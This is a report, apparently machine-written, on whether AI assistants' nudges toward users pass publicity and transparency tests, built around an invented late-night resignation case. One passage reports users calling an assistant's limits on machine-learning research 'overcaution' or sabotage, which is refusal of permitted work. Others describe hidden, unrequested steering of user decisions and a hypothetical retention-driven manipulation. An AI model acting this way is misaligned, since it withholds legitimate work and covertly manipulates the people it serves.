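# Transparency and publicity tests for nudges delivered by AI assistants

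## What is a nudge when it comes in a chat reply?

A nudge is a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably alters what people do, without removing any option or changing its cost much. Governments and companies have used nudges for years, for example to raise pension saving. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can also nudge, because people ask them for help with choices (which treatment, which flat, whether to send the message) and the wording of the reply can affect what they choose. Sometimes the wording pushes users in a direction that the developer picked for the users' own good. Philosophers and behavioural scientists have proposed judging whether such a push is acceptable by testing whether its author could defend it in public and whether the person being nudged could notice it. These tests were developed for cafeterias, forms and public campaigns,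 which differ from a friendly chat reply.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the word "nudge" its present meaning in *Nudge* (2008). The book opens with Carolyn, an invented director of school meals, who finds that rearranging a cafeteria can raise or lower the consumption of many foods by as much as 25%, without bans or price changes. Thaler and Sunstein call her a choice architect and the context she arranges the choice architecture. Putting fruit at eye level counts as a nudge, but banning junk food does not. In another of their examples, Gmail asks users whether they forgot an attachment if they write the word "attachment" and attach nothing. The cafeteria layout and the Gmail prompt are both interface nudges, meaning nudges that are part of a screen, a form or a physical layout. Nudges can have large effects. When American employers began to enrol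 new staff in retirement plans automatically, participation rose from 49% to 86%, according to a 2001 study that *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites.

Carolyn cannot avoid nudging by trying to copy what the children would choose "on their own", because their choices depend on the order of the dishes. An assistant is in the same position, since some option has to come first in its reply.

Thaler and Sunstein call their programme libertarian paternalism. It is paternalist because the choice architect tries to make people better off, "as judged by themselves", and libertarian because anyone who disagrees can easily choose differently. Their definition of a nudge leaves open whether it must be deliberate. A feature of the choice architecture can arise by accident, but in ordinary speech a nudge is something one person does to another. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian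 Paternalism to Nudging*, treat a nudge as a deliberate intervention. For chat it is more useful to separate the feature from the intention, because a language model can have habits of phrasing that nobody planned. This report therefore uses "nudge" for the feature itself, however it arose, and "steering" for any intended influence on what a user believes or does, whether by nudges or by reasons.

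### Reasons and nudges in the same sentence

Nudge theory has included verbal nudges from the start. Thaler and Sunstein count a doctor who describes alternative treatments to a patient as a choice architect. But a doctor also gives reasons, and hardly anyone objects to that. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff place nudges on a scale between rational persuasion, which uses reasons, and coercion, which uses threats.

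The distinction between nudging and persuasion is not clear-cut. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, counts reminders, warnings and GPS directions as nudges, and says that some nudges work simply by informing people. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff accept this broad usage and divide nudges into those that trigger a mental shortcut, those that block one (such as a compulsory pause before a purchase), and those that inform. A shocking health warning on a cigarette packet both informs smokers and exploits a shortcut, because vivid harms come to mind more easily.

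Thaler and Sunstein remark that "Econs", the perfectly rational agents of economics textbooks, would ignore a nudge. This suggests a rough way to separate the nudge in a message from the information. Suppose an assistant writes, "Before you book, remember that this fare is non-refundable." An Econ would want to know that the fare is non-refundable. But if the user has already seen both the refund rule and the low price, an Econ would not care that the assistant repeats only the rule, or that it does so just before the booking. That emphasis and timing are the nudge, and they discourage booking even though the sentence is true.

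The idea that an Econ would ignore a nudge works less well in conversation than in a cafeteria. A user may sensibly take the first option in a reply as the assistant's recommendation, and then the order carries information that even an Econ would use. Some conversational nudges probably work because users take them for advice.

### The moves open to an assistant

Several features of a chat reply can nudge the user. Suppose a user with a failing laptop asks whether to repair or replace it, and the assistant's developer would like people to repair things.

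- Order: the assistant puts repair first and a new machine last.
- Emphasis: repair gets a paragraph with steps, and a new machine gets half a sentence.
- Framing: the assistant writes "nine in ten repairs like this hold for a year", where "one in ten fails within a year" would have been just as accurate.
- Omission: it does not mention that a better second-hand machine costs about as much as the repair.
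- Tone: it calls the repair "a nice job for a Sunday afternoon" and describes the purchase in the voice of a price list.
- Timing: it brings up electronic waste just after the user asks for a link to a shop.
- A closing question: "Do you have a small screwdriver at home?", which treats the repair as settled.

Omissions don't fit the definition of a nudge easily, because a nudge has to leave every option open. If an assistant leaves a second-hand machine out of its reply, the machine is still for sale, but a user who has never thought of it is hardly free to choose it.

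Studies have found that some of these techniques influence people outside chat. Thaler and Sunstein cite one in which the candidate listed first on a ballot gained about 3.5 percentage points. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* mentions the old finding that patients are much more likely to consent to a treatment when they hear its survival rate rather than its mortality rate.

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested whether such effects persist in a chat. A chatbot gave classic choice problems, six across the study, to 1,648 participants. In one, the participant is an assistant professor choosing between jobs at two colleges. Presenting one of the jobs as the participant's current post changed what people chose. The effect size (Cohen's *h*) was about 0.46 after an easy chat and 0.58 after a demanding one;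 by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A similar problem about investments showed no effect. Whether the chatbot gave the distance to a restaurant in miles or in minutes made no reliable difference.

The demanding chat, in which participants had to keep track of several artists' fees and ratings, had a larger effect on framing. The framing effect rose from about 0.21 to 0.73 in a choice between a safe and a risky plan, and from 0.23 to 0.57 in a choice between car and public transport. The transport result is hard to read as a pure nudge because the framing was a note about the environment, which is also a reason for the choice. Mental arithmetic also differs from tiredness, but the results give some support to the idea that wording sways tired users more than rested ones.

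There is also some evidence that closing questions affect users. Pilli and Nallur describe work by Yamamoto on "suggestive endings", which draw on people's urge to resume an unfinished task. Users who saw these endings asked follow-up questions and reflected for longer.

### Where a developer can set the steering

The user sees only a reply, but the steering in it can enter at four points.

Training is the earliest stage at which a nudge can enter a chat reply. The developer rewards some kinds of answer over others until the model produces them unasked. Training also leaves habits that the developer didn't intend. In early 2026, ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins in answers on unrelated subjects. Exame's *O Claude manda você dormir* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the reward signal for a playful personality option called "Nerdy" had favoured answers with creature metaphors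 76.2% of the time, and that the habit spread to users who had never switched that option on.

Claude kept telling users to go to bed, one of them at 8:30 in the morning. Some users suspected a wellbeing feature, and others a scheme to save computing power. Fortune (2026) thought both unlikely because Claude has no information about a user's usage. IBM's *Why is Claude telling you to go to sleep?* (2026) reports that Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the behaviour a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix, though he added that it was "very useful when right". If he is right about the cause, Claude was nudging people without anyone intending it to, and users could not have known that from the replies.

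A nudge can also come from the system prompt, the instructions that the developer, or a business building on the developer's model, gives the model before the user's first message. Users do not usually see them. One line, such as "late at night, encourage people to sleep on big decisions", is enough to create a nudge, and the developer can add or delete it without retraining the model.

Steering can also come from an automatic switch. Software around the model detects a trigger, such as the hour, the length of the session or the word "resign", and then adds an instruction mid-conversation or passes the user to a different model. Two people using the same product may then be treated differently, as may one person before and after midnight. Companies distinguish this from training. In November 2026 a user complained that Claude sabotages machine-learning research. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution'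 Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company does not degrade such answers "at serving time" but had limited some of one model's research skills in training. That dispute was not about wellbeing, but a developer who wants users to get more sleep could also use either an automatic switch or training.

The wording of the individual reply comes last. The model writes it anew each time, so the same instruction may produce a passing remark in one chat and a short lecture in another, and normally no employee reads the reply before the user does. Carolyn chooses both the aim and where the fruit goes, but with an assistant the developer chooses the aim and the model chooses the words, so it is harder to say who the choice architect is.

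### A resignation email at 2 a.m.

In an invented case, a user who has been chatting with an assistant for three hours asks it at 2 a.m. for a resignation email. The assistant writes a usable draft but also remarks that the user must be tired. Under the draft it lists possible next steps, with "send it in the morning" at the top. It describes staying in the job as "keeping your options open" and ends by asking whom the user has talked to about resigning. Unknown to the user, the developer has instructed the model, in the system prompt, to slow down late-night decisions.

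By Thaler and Sunstein's definition, the reply contains several nudges. The user has the email and can still send it in ten seconds, so the reply hasn't removed any option or changed the incentives. The order of the list, the flattering description of staying and the closing question all favour delay. The remark about tiredness gives a real reason to wait, but it is also partly a nudge because the assistant chose to raise it just as the user was about to act. The reply also omits the possible disadvantages of waiting, such as a notice period that starts a month later if the user misses a deadline.

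This is wellbeing-motivated steering, which aims at the user's own good and not the gain of the developer or a third party. The developer could cite *Nudge*, in which Thaler and Sunstein favour cooling-off periods for decisions that people make rarely and in a state of high emotion. A resignation at that hour may well fit that description. They even propose a "Civility Check" for angry emails, which in its stronger version would hold the message unless the sender asked again after 24 hours. The phrase "as judged by themselves" makes this defence harder, because this user may have made up their mind in March and stayed up only to get the wording right. A rule about late-night decisions is therefore open to Barton and Grüne-Yanoff's objection that people's preferences differ so much that almost any nudge will push somebody away from what they really want.

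A developer could pursue the same aim with a pop-up. OpenAI announced "gentle reminders during long sessions to encourage breaks" in a post that VICE dates to August 4, 2025. In the pop-up, OpenAI asks whether this is "a good time for a break", and the user can carry on or press a button marked "This was helpful", according to Business Today (2025). Claude also has break reminders, which Bonifacic (2026) recommends in *How To Use Claude's Reflect Dashboard*.

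If the 2 a.m. chat used such a pop-up and left the email draft plain, the reminder would appear in its own box, with the same text for everyone. The user could close it and go back to the draft. It would concern the length of the session, not the resignation. The steered reply mixes help and steering in the same few paragraphs, which the model wrote for this user and which bear on the decision itself. Someone who wanted only the help would have to work out which parts to discount.

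OpenAI also announced a conversational change in its post. When a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give an answer. OpenAI told the public about this policy, unlike the developer in the resignation case.

The first question about the 2 a.m. reply is whether it passes two tests. The publicity principle requires that the developer could defend the hidden line publicly to the people it affects. What the philosopher Luc Bovens calls token transparency requires that the user could recognise each instance of the influence as it happens. Whether a tired person would actually notice is a separate question, for experiments to answer. Another question is whether the user would still wait until morning if the assistant said outright that it was trying to slow them down.

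## What does the publicity principle ask of an assistant's developer?

Thaler and Sunstein took the publicity principle from the philosopher John Rawls. In its simplest form, it forbids a government to choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. For AI assistants, this means a developer may not steer users by a policy it could not or would not defend to them. In the resignation case, the developer would have to consider what it could tell its users if its hidden line about late-night decisions leaked.

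Thaler and Sunstein defend the principle partly on practical grounds, since a government faces embarrassment, "and perhaps much worse", if an indefensible policy and the reasons for it become public. They mention the Abu Ghraib prison, where those who took part in the abuse or approved it might have benefited from the principle. They consider respect a more important reason, because a government that adopts policies it could not defend in public treats its citizens as "tools for its own manipulation". A developer that is sure its system prompt will never leak has little embarrassment to fear, but it still owes its users respect.

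Thaler and Sunstein write mostly about governments, but they recommend the publicity principle "in both the public and private sectors", as Hansen and Jespersen (2013) point out in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*. Thaler later suggested that companies need it more. In a New York Times article quoted in the Systemic Justice Project's *Why Rely on the Nudged to Nudge the Nudgers to Prevent Evil Nudging* (2015), he wrote that the British and American government teams had, as far as he knew, kept to his guidelines for nudging, but that he saw "much more troubling behavior" in the private sector.

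### Kant's test and Rawls's condition

The principle goes back to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that actions affecting the rights of others are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the rule on which a person acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), Kant meant this only as a necessary condition, so a maxim can pass the test and still be unjust. The test is also hypothetical, since Kant imagines an ideal, rational public and nobody has to actually announce their maxim.

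In one of Kant's examples, a large state that plans to absorb a small neighbour cannot announce the plan, because the small states would unite against it. Kant takes this as a sign that the plan is unjust. But a state strong enough to ignore its neighbours could announce the same plan safely, and the plan would be no more just. Similarly, users who have years of notes and habits in a popular assistant may stay with it after an announcement they dislike, so the developer can't treat their staying as approval.

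Publicity can also ruin a just plan. If the police announced the date of a raid on the local mafia, the raid would fail. The philosopher David Luban, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore suggests asking why a policy would fail once people knew of it. The failure counts against the policy only if it happens at least partly for morally good reasons. The small states have a good reason to resist, unlike the mafiosi. If users who learned of the late-night rule stopped following the assistant's advice because they think their job is their own business, that would count against the rule. It would not count against the rule if they stopped only because the remark about tiredness now sounded scripted.

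In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls's publicity condition requires people choosing principles of justice for their society to assume that everyone will know them. *Publicity in morality* (Hooker, 2010) describes the same idea for moral rules in general, which must be fit to be "widely known and explicitly recognized", to be taught, and to justify one's behaviour to others. This is more demanding than the principle in *Nudge*. Thaler and Sunstein are closer to Kant in that they ask of each policy only whether its author could defend it, not whether everyone will know about it.

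Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, disagreed with Kant. He held that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and even that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. A developer reasons like Sidgwick if it believes that users are better off when it nudges them without their knowledge and would only misunderstand an explanation. Luban replies that even if few people are wise, it hardly follows that the few who lead are among them. A developer may know a good deal about sleep and regret in general, but it knows very little about this user's job.

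### Could defend, or must publish?

A developer could satisfy the publicity principle, as Thaler and Sunstein state it, by writing a good defence of its late-night rule and showing it to nobody. This makes the principle easier to follow, since a company does not have to publish every line of its system prompt. But the company then judges its own defence by imagining how an audience would respond, and people tend to imagine audiences that agree with them.

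For this reason some philosophers want actual publicity as well. Luban argues that officials are most likely to make policies that can withstand publicity if those policies are likely to face it. John Stuart Mill, who opposed the secret ballot, thought that people who must account for their conduct have to work out beforehand what they will say. The political theorist Jon Elster describes "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Public speakers hide selfish motives behind impartial arguments, and they look opportunistic if they later drop those arguments when it suits them. A company that has publicly justified a late-night rule by citing users' need for sleep would find it awkward to abolish it for reducing traffic.

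The evidence for Elster's view is mixed, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Daniel Naurin's study of industry lobbyists in the European Union, who appealed to self-interest more in public than in private. Even so, a company that admits its commercial motive has at least told users something they need to know.

In some passages Thaler and Sunstein themselves ask for more than a defence that is prepared but unpublished. Hansen and Jespersen quote them saying that a government which changes the default for organ donation "should not be secretive about what it is doing". Of officials who use cleverly worded signs and descriptions, they write that "they should be happy to reveal both their methods and their motives". An assistant nudges largely by wording, so this remark is more relevant to chat than anything they say about cafeterias. It doesn't settle how or when a developer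 should reveal its methods.

### Open policies with quiet details

A police force can say openly that some of its patrol cars are unmarked, and explain why, without publishing their number plates. This is second-order publicity, in which an authority keeps its individual acts secret but publicly defends the policy of keeping them secret.

The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson turn the idea into a criterion, quoted in Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*. Under this criterion, the government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding details. Citizens must be able to decide in advance whether the policy is justified, and to review the details afterwards.

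A developer could meet most of this with a short notice: "Late at night, our assistant may encourage you to sleep on big decisions. It won't always mention that it is doing so." Users would then know that this kind of influence is in use, which Bovens calls type transparency, but not which replies contained it. Reviewing the details afterwards is harder, because the user would need a way to find out the next day that the rule had been active during the resignation chat, and a notice on a help page does not provide one.

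Sagar objects that whoever keeps the secret also decides how much can safely be revealed, so outsiders get only very general reasons. He reports that for half a century American officials turned down requests for even the most general information about the intelligence agencies' budget, saying it might expose "sources and methods". A developer could similarly claim that fuller disclosure would help people get round its safeguards, and users could not check that claim.

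Another difficulty is that a policy survives publicity more easily when it is described more generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of courts that aim at social peace but let people believe they aim at justice, because this makes people more willing to accept their judgments. The courts could not announce this without defeating their purpose, but they could announce a vaguer rule, that institutions may let people mistake one legitimate goal for another when this works best. An AI company could likewise publish a sentence such as "our assistant sometimes pursues your long-term interests in ways that are not apparent". That sentence would cover almost any hidden nudge, and users would not know what to look out for.

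The comparison with unmarked cars is also weaker than it seems. The police hide their cars from drivers who might break the law, whereas the developer hides its nudge from the person it wants to help, who has done nothing wrong. The police also have a mandate. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) bases the state's right to keep some secrets on the authority that citizens give their representatives, whom they can also hold to account. Users of an assistant have not elected its developer, and accepting the terms of service is a poor substitute. Second-order publicity can still justify some secrecy in chat, but it would more easily justify withholding the exact phrases a model learned in training than the fact that the model favours one of the user's options.

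### Does publicity ask too little?

Hansen and Jespersen object that a policy can be straightforwardly paternalistic even if its maker is able and willing to defend it. Suppose a developer sincerely believes nobody should resign at night, and so makes an assistant that refuses to write resignation emails before 8 a.m. If the developer would willingly defend this in public, the assistant would pass the publicity principle even though it takes away an option.

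The complaint is correct, but it matters only to someone who thinks publicity is enough, and Kant did not. Thaler and Sunstein separately require that people remain free to choose and be better off "as judged by themselves", and the refusing assistant breaks the first requirement.

Subliminal advertising, which flashes up messages too briefly for viewers to consciously see, is a more serious problem for Thaler and Sunstein. They say that people resent it because it influences them without informing them, which makes it look like a plain breach of publicity. But they tend to think it would still be unacceptable if the authorities disclosed it in advance, since manipulation of this kind is objectionable "precisely because it is invisible and thus impossible to ...".

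A government that announced its subliminal messages and defended them in public would satisfy the publicity principle. If the messages are still unacceptable, they must violate some other principle, which Hansen and Jespersen identify as a stronger demand for visibility. The same argument applies to chat. If a developer announces that its assistant nudges people at night, no particular nudge becomes easier to see, and a user who reads "keeping your options open" may not connect it with a notice they read in spring.

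Requiring nudges to be visible may be too demanding. Hansen and Jespersen observe that it would rule out smaller cafeteria plates, which lead people to eat less without thinking about it. It would also rule out the stripes painted before a dangerous curve on Chicago's Lake Shore Drive, which make drivers feel that they are speeding up, although Thaler and Sunstein use those stripes as an example of a nudge. The requirement also leads to a paradox. If no design is neutral, a choice architect who knows that an unnoticed feature affects people must either ignore that knowledge and neglect their welfare, or use it and break the rule. An assistant can avoid this problem because, unlike a plate, it can explain why it put one option first.

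In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein (2018) says it is "a bit daft" to call many nudges covert. He argues that a warning works only if people see it, and that American officials have generally adopted nudges only after a period of public comment. He concedes that diners can see that the fruit is more prominent than the brownies without knowing why. He also wants transparency, public debate and independent monitoring to constrain official nudges. In his earlier reply to critics, he agreed with the philosopher Chris Mills that nudges threaten autonomy far less if opting out is easy and publicity and transparency are guaranteed.

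A guarantee requires more than a willingness to defend the policy if asked. Sunstein's defence of government nudges rests largely on procedures that actually took place, such as public comment and newspaper coverage. A hidden line in a system prompt has gone through no such procedures, so a developer cannot use his defence without first publishing something.

### The late-night rule in public

To apply the principle to the resignation email, the developer first has to say what its policy is. A fair description would be: "Late at night, our assistant encourages people to postpone big decisions. It does this through the order and wording of its suggestions and through questions, and it does not say that we told it to." This covers the aim, the trigger, the means and the secrecy, and a developer that leaves any of them out is defending a different policy from the one it has. "We help people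 make decisions they will be glad of" is too general, because it would pass the test whatever the assistant did. The exact wording of the 2 a.m. reply is too specific, and the developer could not have published it beforehand because the model wrote it on the spot.

If training produced a habit by accident, as may have happened with Claude's bedtime advice, the habit doesn't reflect a policy. But once the developer knows about the habit and decides to keep it, that decision is a policy the developer should be able to defend.

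A government's public is its citizens, while an assistant's public must include at least everyone the rule may steer, not only the average user. *Power to Nudge* argues that governments can make their nudging transparent and subject it to democratic control. Users have no comparable control over a company, so the developer should address its defence to the people with most reason to complain, such as a nurse on night shifts, for whom 2 a.m. is the middle of the working day, or the user who made the decision back in March.

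The developer can give users a reasonable justification. Tired people send emails that they regret, a resignation is hard to take back, and a few hours' delay usually does no harm. The assistant wrote the draft as asked, and the user could send it at once. Most users would probably accept these as reasons for the assistant to mention the late hour and list "send it in the morning" first.

The nurse could reply that the time of night doesn't show how tired she is. The developer can meet her objection by letting users switch the rule off, or by having the assistant ask about their working hours. The developer would find it harder to answer a user who waited until morning and missed a notice deadline that the assistant had left out. A company could not comfortably tell that user, "We kept quiet about the deadline so that you would sleep on it." The omission fails the publicity principle both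 because it would be embarrassing to admit and because it disrespects the user. The flattering phrase "keeping your options open" is a milder failure of the same kind.

A survey of 952 people in Sweden and the United States, discussed by Sunstein, offers a little evidence about how a real public might react. In it, 82.6% of the Swedes and 76.4% of the Americans accepted a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, but fewer than half of the Americans accepted automatic enrolment as an organ donor or an automatic climate fee on flights. Sunstein's explanation is that people do not want choice architects to use their inertia or inattention against them when the decision is costly or morally sensitive. Resigning is costly, and the user's attention is poor at 2 a.m., which suggests that the late-night rule would meet more resistance than the cafeteria layout. However, the survey did not cover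 chat, and Sunstein notes that people may reject what they ought on reflection to endorse.

Whether the developer can defend keeping the rule secret depends on why it does so. If it stays silent only because it never thought of telling anyone, it can publish the rule and lose nothing. If it stays silent because it expects users to switch the rule off, then by Luban's reasoning it has to ask why they would. Many would because they want to decide for themselves when to resign, which is a good reason and makes the secrecy hard to defend. So the advice to wait passes the publicity principle, the omitted deadline fails, and the silence about the rule passes only if the developer would be content for users to find out. None of this requires the assistant to tell the user at 2 a.m. what it is doing.

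### If the real aim is longer use

Now suppose the reply is the same, word for word, but the developer wants people to use the product for longer. The developer has found in tests that users who postpone a decision come back the next day, and that a closing question keeps them typing. It includes the question about whom the user has talked to so that the conversation will continue for another half-hour.

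An honest description of the policy would now be: "Late at night, our assistant encourages people to postpone decisions, because people with unfinished business return." Users who read this would discount the advice or leave, and rightly, since they had thought it came from concern for them. The policy therefore fails Luban's version of the test. It also fails Thaler and Sunstein's, because it uses people as tools.

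This verdict depends on counting the motive as part of the policy. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of Kant, the test covers only the maxim, and the actual motive behind an action need not be fit for disclosure. A developer that wrote "encourage people to sleep on big decisions" into its system prompt could then defend that sentence in public without disclosing the retention figures. Thaler and Sunstein's version covers motives too. Their practical argument concerns what happens if "the policy and its grounds" become public, and they expect those who use framing to reveal their motives. Their version is better for a company whose motives users cannot see.

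The motives will often be mixed. A company may care about its users' sleep and also be pleased that rested users renew their subscriptions. The policy can still be defensible, since a company can say openly that it hopes to profit by treating people well. Outsiders would learn more from what the company does when the two aims conflict. If the late-night rule began to reduce use and the company then dropped it, the rule's purpose was not wellbeing. Outsiders could find this out only if they could see both the rule and the company's reasons for changing it.

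## What do Bovens and Hansen and Jespersen ask beyond publicity?

A developer can satisfy the publicity principle without its users noticing any nudge, because the principle requires only that the developer could defend the nudge publicly. The user with the resignation email sees only the assistant's reply, not that defence. Luc Bovens therefore asks whether a watchful person could recognise each nudge as it happens. Pelle Guldborg Hansen and Andreas Maaløe Jespersen ask whether the person being nudged could reasonably be expected to recognise it.

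### From an announcement to a watchful person

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, builds his test on subliminal images, which Thaler and Sunstein reject even if the government announces them. In his example, a government wants to reduce obesity in a group with poor eating habits, so it splices pictures of happy carrot-eaters, too brief for anyone to see, into a television programme the group watches. If the government also announces that it will use subliminal images to combat social problems, it has type transparency, because citizens know that it uses this kind of influence. But it could make the same announcement about cafeteria layouts, so type transparency can't explain why Thaler and Sunstein accept cafeteria layouts and reject subliminal images.

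For Bovens, the difference is whether people can detect a nudge each time it is used. A student in the food line can see how the staff have arranged the food. Employees in Save More Tomorrow, a scheme that asks staff to commit part of next year's raise to their pension, can see that the form has come early. Nobody can see the carrot-eaters without special equipment. He concludes that an announcement is not enough and that nudges also need token transparency.

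Taken strictly, this would mean putting a billboard next to the food. Bovens drafts one, which explains that people tend to take what comes first, that many customers are trying to lose weight, and that the healthier snacks therefore come earlier in the line. He expects such a notice to weaken the nudge, because these techniques "do work best in the dark". He argues that they work through causes that people would not accept as reasons. Car buyers, for example, will add an expensive radio on the day they buy the car, but would never pay that much for the same radio a day later. Once somebody points this out, they try to be more consistent. Bovens expects diners who learn about the food order to correct themselves in the same way. Researchers have since tested this prediction.

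Bovens settles for in-principle token transparency. Most diners may never notice how the food is arranged, provided that a watchful person could identify the intention behind it and alert others if the government oversteps its mandate. If voters approved subliminal images, they would have no way to check how the government used them and could only hope that it would not insert advertisements for its own re-election.

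Experts with the right equipment could presumably catch a government doing that. Bovens still thinks it important that ordinary people can choose to watch for nudges themselves, because a majority may elect a government that promises to nudge while a minority does not want anyone to interfere with their preferences. People in that minority can protect themselves only if everyone who chooses to look can unmask every nudge. The nurse on night shifts belongs to such a minority if a developer wrote its late-night rule with day workers in mind.

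Transparency is only one of Bovens's conditions. He worries less about a nudge when it helps people do what they want overall, for instance by countering forgetfulness or weakness of will. He worries more about what he calls cases of Exception, in which someone is confident they won't regret a choice that people like them usually regret, and may be right. The user who decided in March to resign could well be an Exception. Bovens also fears that constant nudging may make people less capable of running their own lives, though he admits this is hard to test. He has little objection when people choose to be nudged, as when someone picks a partner partly for their nudging. A user who had asked the assistant to slow them down at night would have little to complain about.

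### What the user could be expected to see

Bovens does not say how watchful a watchful person has to be. Hansen and Jespersen call a nudge transparent if the person nudged could "reasonably be expected" to see, from the nudge itself, both the intention behind it and the means it uses. This report calls that standard epistemic transparency. Hansen and Jespersen describe it as close to token transparency but more specific. It is stricter than the in-principle version. Bovens accepts the rearranged cafeteria because a watchful diner could work out its purpose, but Hansen and Jespersen list it as non-transparent.

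Hansen and Jespersen combine this test with a distinction from psychology between automatic thinking, which is fast and effortless, and reflective thinking, which is slow and deliberate. In their view, every nudge acts on automatic thinking. A type 1 nudge changes behaviour without reflection, as when drivers brake because narrowed side-lines make the road seem to shrink. A type 2 nudge uses automatic thinking to direct a person's attention or supply the premises of a reflective choice. For example, the picture of a fly in a urinal catches a man's eye and leads him to decide to aim. The labels "type 1" and "type 2" are unrelated to type transparency. Together, the two distinctions give four kinds of nudge, each with different requirements for the choice architect.

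| Kind of nudge | Examples | What the choice architect should do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent type 2 | The fly in the urinal; "look right" painted on London streets; a driving-licence form on which applicants must answer yes, no or undecided about organ donation | Take responsibility for a mild disturbance |
| Transparent type 1 | Relaxing music as passengers board a plane; fake potholes painted on a road; printers set to print on both sides | Take full responsibility for the effect, be ready to defend the nudge publicly, and make it easy to complain |
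| Non-transparent type 1 | Smaller plates; cafeterias without trays; organ donation as the default | Actively disclose the aims and means, follow democratic procedures, and possibly obtain general consent |
| Non-transparent type 2 | Clever framing of medical risks; an ice-cream freezer with its lid off; lotteries that make people overestimate a small chance | Abstain, unless each person explicitly consents to each instance |

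Hansen and Jespersen object more strongly to framing than to smaller plates, even though framing leaves people thinking and plate size bypasses thought altogether. Their reason is that people are held responsible for the decisions that framing influences. When a patient agrees to surgery after the doctor has dwelt on the survivors, everyone treats the decision as the patient's own, although the doctor's wording helped to produce it. Someone who eats less from a small plate has made no decision for which others would hold them to account. Announcing in general that framing is used does not solve the problem, because people are held responsible for particular actions. Hansen and Jespersen allow one possible exception, for nudges that help to enforce important, democratically made laws where a breach may directly harm others.

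Nearly all conversational nudges are type 2, because users have to read the reply and think about it. Under this scheme, a developer's duties therefore depend almost entirely on whether the user can see the nudge. A type 2 nudge is the most acceptable kind if the user can see it and the least acceptable if not.

Transparent nudges can have side effects too. Road planners in Philadelphia burned ten sets of illusory speed bumps into half a mile of road, and average speeds fell from 38 to 23 miles per hour within a month. Drivers see through the illusion once they pass it. Hansen and Jespersen hold the planners responsible if drivers then learn to ignore real bumps. An assistant that often tells people they must be tired could cause similar harm, because users may start to ignore the remark even when it matters.

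### Correcting an influence that nobody sees

Hansen and Jespersen do not ban all non-transparent nudges, because a strict visibility rule would paradoxically forbid choice architects from correcting features that influence people anyway. A doctor, for example, has to describe a treatment somehow, and her wording affects patients whether or not they notice.

A developer could face the same problem. Suppose it discovers that its model always lists "resign now" first because of an accident of training, and that more people resign at night as a result. A strict visibility rule would forbid the developer from quietly reversing the order, even though the accidental order influences users just as invisibly and keeping it would now also be a decision.

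Hansen and Jespersen avoid part of the paradox by setting different duties for different nudges. An employer, for example, may introduce smaller plates if it tells the staff why. For framing they recommend something close to abstention, so they need another way out of the paradox. They argue that an architect can often avoid taking sides, and cite ballots that list candidates in random order and organ-donor forms with fairly neutral wording. The doctor could give both the survival rate and the mortality rate. An assistant could shuffle its suggestions, but users often want to know which one it thinks best, and a random order would mislead anyone who took the first for a recommendation. Explaining the order would serve them better.

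### Do nudges fail when people see them?

Hansen and Jespersen also reject Bovens's claim that transparency weakens nudges. The fly in the urinal and a sticker next to a light switch both work because people see them. They think transparency undermines a nudge mainly when it is type 2 and the person rejects its goal. For example, they imagine a reader of Spiked, a libertarian blog that had declared "war on nudge", who recognises the fly as a nudge and decides to pee on the wall. If they are right, losing the effect matters little, because transparency then filters out changes in behaviour that people do not support.

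This reply refutes the idea that every nudge depends on people's ignorance, but it is less convincing for the nudges that Bovens had in mind. In his radio example, buyers correct themselves because they notice that the day of purchase is no reason to spend more, and they need not object to anybody's goal. Similarly, a diner who wants to lose weight might stop responding to the order of the food once she knows about it, even though she is grateful for the thought. Only experiments can settle the disagreement about Save More Tomorrow. Bovens suspects that employees would be less inclined to join if someone explained its psychology to them, while Hansen and Jespersen name the scheme as a nudge that is transparent and works.

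The dispute affects how much a developer would lose by being open about the nudge in the 2 a.m. reply. If Hansen and Jespersen are right, the users who stopped following the advice would mostly be those who never wanted anyone to slow them down. On Bovens's account, some users who would have been glad of the delay would also stop following it.

### Who is behind the nudge?

Hansen later added a requirement that people be able to infer who designed a nudge, as well as the intention and the means. This is how he defines a transparent nudge in notes for a round table in Paris, where he appears under his first name, Pelle (2017). He compares such a nudge to a speech act, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for something people do by speaking, such as warning or promising. A warning succeeds only if the hearer understands it as one, which Austin called uptake. Hansen adds that a nudge may be transparent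 to some people and not to others, depending on what they know. Whether it is transparent is therefore an empirical question, separate from whether it is right.

The additional requirement matters a great deal in chat but little on a London street, where pedestrians can easily guess who painted "look right". The user at 2 a.m. may think that the model worked out its advice from what they had written, that the developer trained it to be cautious, or that the business running the product gave it an instruction. They may see that the reply is meant to get them to wait without realising that somebody decided this in advance for everyone who writes at that hour. That is enough to make all the moves in the reply fail under the revised definition.

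It is also unclear how much of the intention behind a nudge a person has to see. A man at the urinal can tell that someone wants him to aim better, but not whether the owner cares about hygiene or the cleaning bill, and the difference hardly matters. The user can likewise tell that the assistant favours delay, but not whether the developer cares about their sleep or wants them back tomorrow, since the reply would be the same. Here the further purpose matters as much as it did under the publicity principle. Hansen and Jespersen's examples suggest that seeing the immediate aim is enough, but that standard is too low for an assistant.

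### Why it matters whether people can see a nudge

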